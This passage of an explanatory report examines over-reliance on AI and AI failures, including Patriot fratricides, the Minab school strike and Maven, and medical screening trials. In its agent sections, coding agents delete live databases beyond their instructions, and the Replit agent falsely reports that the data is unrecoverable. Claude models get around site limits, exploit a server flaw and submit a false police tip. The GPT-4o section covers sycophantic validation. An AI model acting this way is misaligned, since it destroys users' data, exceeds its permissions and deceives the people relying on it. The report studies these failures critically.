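If the Polish effect is real, it may also mean that trials overstate the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that difference arose because exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at examinations without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

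### Injury reports from sinus surgery

None of these studies shows that AI injured a patient. There are reports of injuries, but they are hard to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Before its maker added AI in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving the system. Afterwards it received at least 100, at least ten of which described injured patients. Some alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place.

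Such reports do not show that the device caused an injury. The FDA does not confirm them before publication, they are often incomplete, and a hospital may file one just because the device was in use when something went wrong. The number of reports may also have risen because surgeons used the system more often, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing the number of operations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, denies that the system or its AI caused the injuries.

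An investigation would need to establish what the screen showed, where the instrument was and what else the surgeon could see. If the screen was wrong and the surgeon had good reason to doubt it, over-reliance may have contributed. If nothing else revealed the error, the fault would lie mainly with the device.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger, because a randomised trial followed patients' outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

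Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better measure of benefit is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but chance could explain the difference.

The Swedish AI had a different job from the one in the nursing experiment. It scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. The score mainly determined how many radiologists read the mammogram. Most went to one, and those with the highest scores went to two. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a low score, one radiologist still examined her images, whereas a nurse who accepts a low score may move on to the next patient.

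Workflow is probably only part of the explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists also had the images in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. But Dratsch made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong on purpose, while the Swedish radiologists used a real product that was presumably right far more often. The Swedish radiologists may have been just as easy to mislead when it was wrong.

The trial tested radiologists and AI together, as Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend, and its results include any cancers that radiologists missed because a low AI score reassured them. It did not meet their other requirement, which is to examine separately the cases where the AI performs badly. Women whose cancers the software tends to underrate could be worse off than they would be with two radiologists, even though women in the AI group did better on average.

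## Air defence and targeting: the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school strike

Air-defence crews may have only a minute to question a computer's warning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, after falsely reporting incoming missiles. People were in charge both times and did not prevent the shootdowns. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and by several counts killed more than 100 children. The military had used AI software to prepare its targets, but people still dispute whether the software contributed to the mistake.

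### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers. In Iraq, its assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

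At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have.

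The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was an aircraft, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio link to a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby.

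US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules, the crew's training and the computer's criteria among the causes.

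### A second look that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, describes how this safeguard failed on April 2.

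Radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused an interceptor to launch. It flew towards the false track, but its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

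Central Command's summary differs on one point. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes it as finding that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that headquarters then made the same mistake. In both accounts, a second level of command did not correct the first level's mistake.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

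### Why nobody overruled the system

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even if the system mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, a few such errors were likely. Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, but most of the traffic over Iraq was friendly aircraft.

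*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot was misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and crews never learned about it in training. Patriot's tests had therefore revealed the weakness, unlike the tests of Ford's emergency brakes, which left out the conditions of the two fatal crashes.

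Crews instead learned to react fast and trust the system. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened that trust. The general who asked for the laboratory's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training was mostly set drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

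### Hawley's argument about untrained crews

Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator approves. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic whatever its mode. An operator who can't tell a false track from a real one has no grounds for refusing to fire, and so approves whatever the computer proposes. CSET notes that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in at least one of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the launch.

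Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, and he tells the story partly as someone the shootdowns proved right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion and called for more operator control. It also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor sharing of information between air-defence systems. An encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch. Even an expert crew might have fired without that reply and with only a minute to decide.

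More training may not be enough either. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in quickly. He would still keep the automation, since operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a large missile attack.

The Air Force first responded by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short. He also reported that similar errors kept occurring in tests of software updates,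 especially when events departed from the script.

### What carries over to AI

The Patriot software of 2003 followed rules that people had written. Many current AI systems learn their criteria from examples, which makes their errors harder to diagnose. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but engineers often can't read a learned model's criteria in the same way. Learning might also produce a better classifier, and Patriot's developers looked to AI to fix its misclassifications.

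The crew would face much the same difficulties with either kind of software. They would still have a minute and little independent information to judge a warning from a system with a history of being right. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but crews would then get even less practice, as Bainbridge warned. It could also fail on inputs that differ from its training data, just as Patriot's rules failed with a Tornado that was coming in to land.

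### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system can also identify threats and launch missiles without human input, but the Navy ran it under different procedures, according to CSET's comparison of the two systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, a kind of doubt the Patriot crew lacked, and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But the same manual told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short, so a Navy crew following it might also have fired at the Tornado.

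Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F and shot it down over the Red Sea. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials said the incident was preventable, even though the ships had faced months of missile and drone attacks.

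The comparison therefore shows that an organisation can influence how much its people trust a machine, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. Establishing that would require error rates for both systems under similar conditions, and ships and land batteries face different traffic and threats.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation and puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To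 Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian authorities had earlier said at least 175 people had died.

The most solid finding about the cause is that Central Command set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. This comes from the military's preliminary inquiry, as reported by the New York Times and cited by Human Rights Watch. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

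At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

Other checks could have caught the error. The Decoder reports that US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

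The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did not review the site either. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review was never mandatory, though it had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

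The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### Whether AI contributed

Central Command prepared the attack with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources. Air Force Times reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, and that it includes Anthropic's Claude model. It has not been publicly established whether or how Claude was used in the Minab strike.

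The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, staff were counting on a check that nobody had promised them, which would be over-reliance even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir intended.

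On one reading, people, rather than AI, were responsible for the error. The database was wrong years before Maven processed the site, and staff working by hand would have had just as much trouble finding the analyst's note. Commanders chose the target and could have ordered more checks. People also decided on the deadline and the staff cuts. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine.

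The other reading is that AI sped up the process so much that it left less room for checking. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to a White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, more than 13,000 in 38 days. If one target file in 1,000 contained a mistake this serious, a campaign of 100 strikes would probably include none, while one of 13,000 would be expected to include 13. Software that lets staff handle more targets will also increase the number of data errors unless checking keeps pace.

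Making target lists faster does not by itself shorten the checks, which weakens the second reading. Staff could have spent the hours they saved on verifying the riskiest targets. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault may have used up that time, and it might have rushed a staff without AI even more. The officials' claim that people expected Maven to find stale data counts against the first reading. If that expectation led anyone to skip a check, the software affected the outcome without making an error.

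Much of the public evidence for over-reliance comes from one set of interviews. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain'* and later reports in other outlets repeat the same Bloomberg investigation, so they do not confirm one another. The officials interviewed were close to the inquiry, but they spoke anonymously and could not share everything. They may also have had reasons to blame a tool or a political decision rather than colleagues.

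### Evidence that could settle the question

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two readings:

- Maven's records could show what staff saw about the site. If the screen displayed the age of the intelligence and nobody reacted, that would point to complacency or haste. If it hid the age, the design would share the blame.
- Work logs could show how long people spent checking the Minab file compared with similar files in earlier campaigns.
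- Messages and interviews could establish whether anyone considered vetting the target. Skipping it because of the deadline would support the first reading, and skipping it because Maven had supposedly covered it would support the second.
- An experiment could give the original file to trained teams, some with Maven and some without, and allow them equal time. If both groups missed the school equally often, Maven's display was probably not the problem.

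Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Running the feature on the Minab file would show whether software could have found the error with the data available, but not whether the older version caused the error.

The Pentagon's report may contain some of this evidence. The investigation began in March, and officials described it as nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. No release had been reported by early December. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of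 completing it, but in October a Pentagon official still described the investigation as ongoing.

### US rules on human judgement

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is needed. Because the directive concerns weapons, it has less bearing on planning software such as Maven, whose target lists go to people for approval.

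The law of war applies more directly to Minab. With or without AI, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. US doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike and for distinguishing military from civilian objects. A 2022 Pentagon policy also called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to ProPublica, but such a policy has little effect without staff to carry it out.

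Hawley's experience suggests that a general requirement for human control may change little in practice. Systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He found that the rule had little influence on how the Army developed or used these systems, and that officials considered it satisfied as long as someone was sitting at the controls.

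## AI agents that deleted live data or acted on real systems

AI agents act on computer systems directly, so they can do harm without anyone following their advice. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live data after the user had told it to change nothing. In April 2026 an agent working on a routine task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Both the Replit user and PocketOS got their data back. Reporters have linked AI tools to several outages at Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. During tests, Anthropic's models sent forms to real government websites, including a false tip about a murder.

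### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to take bookings and payments and to track their vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

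1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a login problem that stopped it from continuing.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed a token, a kind of password that lets a program act for an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses.
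4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and Railway's system carried out the request at once.
5. The volume held the live data, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

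### The agent's error and three missing barriers

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action writes new text that fits the question and may not describe what caused the action. The deletion request is better evidence, and it shows that the agent destroyed something without being asked to.

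Crane had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's own instructions warned against destructive commands. However, the rule on destructive commands that the agent quoted applied to Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes.

The first missing barrier was a limit on the token. Crane writes that Railway never warned him that a token for managing web addresses could also delete live data. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that customers could already create tokens restricted to one project or environment. He concedes that it was not obvious which token to choose, and that the easiest route gave Crane one with access to the whole account. Even a narrower token might not have saved the data, because the restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works rather than which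 actions it allows. A token that could change the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's volume.

Railway's API also did not ask for confirmation before deleting a volume. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the API took effect immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on this.

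The third problem was that wiping a volume also deleted the backups stored with it. Railway had documented this, but Crane says it was easy to miss. Railway kept other copies offsite for disasters such as a fire at a data centre, and these presumably made the recovery possible. Crane did not know about them, and for more than a day Railway's staff could not tell him that the copies would help.

Crane relied on written rules, a token he thought was limited and backups he had not tried to restore. He blames the vendors, who advertise their products as safe for this kind of work, and notes that he had paid for the best model available. Railway had over-relied on its safeguards too. Its chief executive first replied to Crane that the deletion should not have been possible and said, "We have evals for this." Railway does continually test the agent built into its own website, but those tests probably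 didn't cover another company's agent sending requests straight to the API.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a software business community. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

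The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data.

Programmers often enforce a freeze by blocking changes to the live system until someone lifts the block. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so the agent could still write to the live database. He complained afterwards that Replit gave him no way to enforce the freeze.

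PocketOS's agent was working in a separate staging environment, a protection that Lemkin lacked. The separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a token that worked in both staging and production.

### Telling an agent not to act and making the action impossible

An instruction is part of the text a model processes when it produces its next action. Training makes the model likely to comply, but nothing stops the action if it doesn't. A permission check is a separate program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. The bookkeeper in the invented example could tell her assistant never to send a payment without her approval, or she could give it a bank login that can prepare payments but not send them. Only the restricted login would still prevent the payment if the assistant misunderstood her.

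A trial period without a violation is weak evidence that an instruction works. An agent that breaks the instruction once in 10,000 tasks would probably complete the first 1,000 without breaking it, but at 500 tasks a day it would break the instruction about once every 20 days.

Which program enforces the limit also matters. Cursor has a Plan Mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode. Crane argues that the company holding the data should enforce the limits in its tokens and API, where a fault in the agent's software cannot remove them.

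Permissions help only if someone sets them correctly, and people often loosen them to save time. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including years of course data. Amazon's support staff later helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes. Claude Code can ask for approval before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it run without asking, and others may get into the habit of approving its requests unread.

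Some agents also need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. An agent that maintains a database must be able to change it, so blocking every deletion would make the agent useless. The owner can still limit how much the agent can delete at once, or make sure somebody can restore the deleted data.

### Amazon's outages of late 2025 and March 2026

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The outage in mid-December affected a system that shows customers what they are spending. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a reply the day after the report, arguing that a careless person or a badly written script with the same access could have deleted the same data.

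A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see account details for six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that mentioned AI among the contributing factors. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) compares the press reports with the company's answers. Amazon also issued another statement.

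| | Reporters' accounts | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Extent | 13 hours | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| An earlier incident | Another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in a separate outage | User error again, with no effect on a customer-facing AWS service |
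| The March incidents | The note blamed a "trend of incidents" partly on "Gen-AI assisted changes", and the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting | Only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Response in March | A senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

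Both accounts of the December incident describe an engineer whose access was too broad, and Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but it does not address whether a person trying to fix the problem would have chosen to do so.

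Both sides also have reasons to favour their version. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. The employees spoke anonymously, and some doubted that AI tools were very useful for most of their work, because the tools could make mistakes. They said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to code with AI every week and was tracking how many did.

Amazon's March statement is harder to accept as it stands. It says the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", but also says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Acting on that advice without checking it was over-reliance, although a colleague who had read the same wiki page might have given the same advice. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one engineer's mistake spread so far, which would have been a weakness with or without AI.

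The deleted reference to AI proves little, because nobody outside the company knows whether the person who removed it was correcting an error or avoiding embarrassment. Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The best test would compare how often changes made with and without AI cause outages, adjusting for how risky the changes were. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people now rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether." If that is common, changes made with AI could cause more outages even if the tools make no more mistakes than people do.

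### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

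Anthropic describes most of this behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The PocketOS agent did the same when it hit a login problem and searched for another token. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations there.

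Other cases look more like misunderstandings. An unreleased model sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the police form with a claim to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything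 destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks that Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The people who wrote the instructions had not foreseen that sample content entered in a form could be a false statement to the police.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until then because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it for review. They have not explained why it went to spam, so it's unclear whether a more convincing tip would have reached a detective. Anthropic describes the impact of all the cases it has found so far as minimal, and nothing public contradicts this. But the safeguard that stopped the Philadelphia tip was the police's own, and they had not agreed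 to take part in a test.

These were milder than some other events that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), White House officials now insist that AI companies report security incidents and fix their causes.

### Changes after each event

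| Event | What the company changed |
|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases for development and live use, a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss, and easier restoring from backups |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A mandatory second review before anyone gets access to live systems, and staff training |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Updated internal guidance |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, delays deleting the backups too, and is reconsidering how customers choose tokens |
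| Anthropic, October 2026 | No live internet access in internal evaluations for now, a new validation step for the kind of test that produced the tip, and changes to training |

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have limited the PocketOS incident to a brief interruption, and it works just as well when a person or a script makes the mistake. But somebody has to notice the deletion within those 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because a missing database is obvious, but a deleted archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter would already be permanently lost. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites records with wrong values.

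The change to tokens was still only planned when Abdelwahab wrote. He recommends that customers connect their agents through a newer Railway service, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's computer. He claims that an agent there cannot "go rogue", but this is true at most of agents that connect through that service. The PocketOS agent used a different route, which would still be open to any agent that found an old token with full access.

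A delay does not help with actions that take effect outside the company, since nobody can take back a form once the police have it. Such actions must be blocked or approved beforehand. Crane wants approvals that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" in a box would slow a person down, but an agent can type the word as easily as it sends the request. Amazon's second review meets Crane's standard if the reviewer is a person who looks at the change itself.

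Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard, an automatic monitor that blocks a model's action before it runs if the model seems to be escaping its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The monitor was not aimed at cases like the one in Philadelphia, where the model was meant to have internet access and used an ordinary public form.

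Cutting off internet access prevents a repeat in internal evaluations, but not in ordinary work. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic plans to keep the cutoff in place until its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, Anthropic will learn less from its internal evaluations about how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers' agents work.

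## Consumer chatbots: harm to users after release tests were passed

People usually consult a chatbot alone, so no colleague or clinician sees a bad answer before the user acts on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, after it had done well in tests and user trials. The update flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a trial published in 2026, people who asked chatbots about medical problems did no better than people who used other sources, although the same models did well when tested without users. Families and nine American states have sued OpenAI over harm to users, including suicides, delusions and dangerous advice. Their allegations remain unproven.

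### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

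The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

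An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user might click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises a plan to quit a job, then regret quitting a month later.

Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's general behavior:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good.
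- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. The update's results were good but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

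The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people approved of the answers, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to produce answers that people approve of. A sycophantic model should do well in such a trial, and adding more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The rule of three has little relevance here, because the flattery was common enough to observe if anyone had been measuring it.

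OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days was long enough for a great many of them to encounter the update. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected its effects to be subtle.

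OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised that behavior problems could block a release even when quantitative results were good. It also planned a form of staged release, in which volunteers would try some updates first. GPT-4o stayed in use, and the company later admitted that the model had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

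OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

OpenAI said only that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. One likely reason is that a language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. This is little more than the user's question at first, but after hundreds of messages it is mostly the user's view of events and the model's own sympathetic replies, and a harmful answer may fit that text better than a refusal. If developers trained and tested a model mainly on short exchanges, a conversation that lasts for weeks is a distribution shift, meaning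 that it differs from the data used in training and testing.

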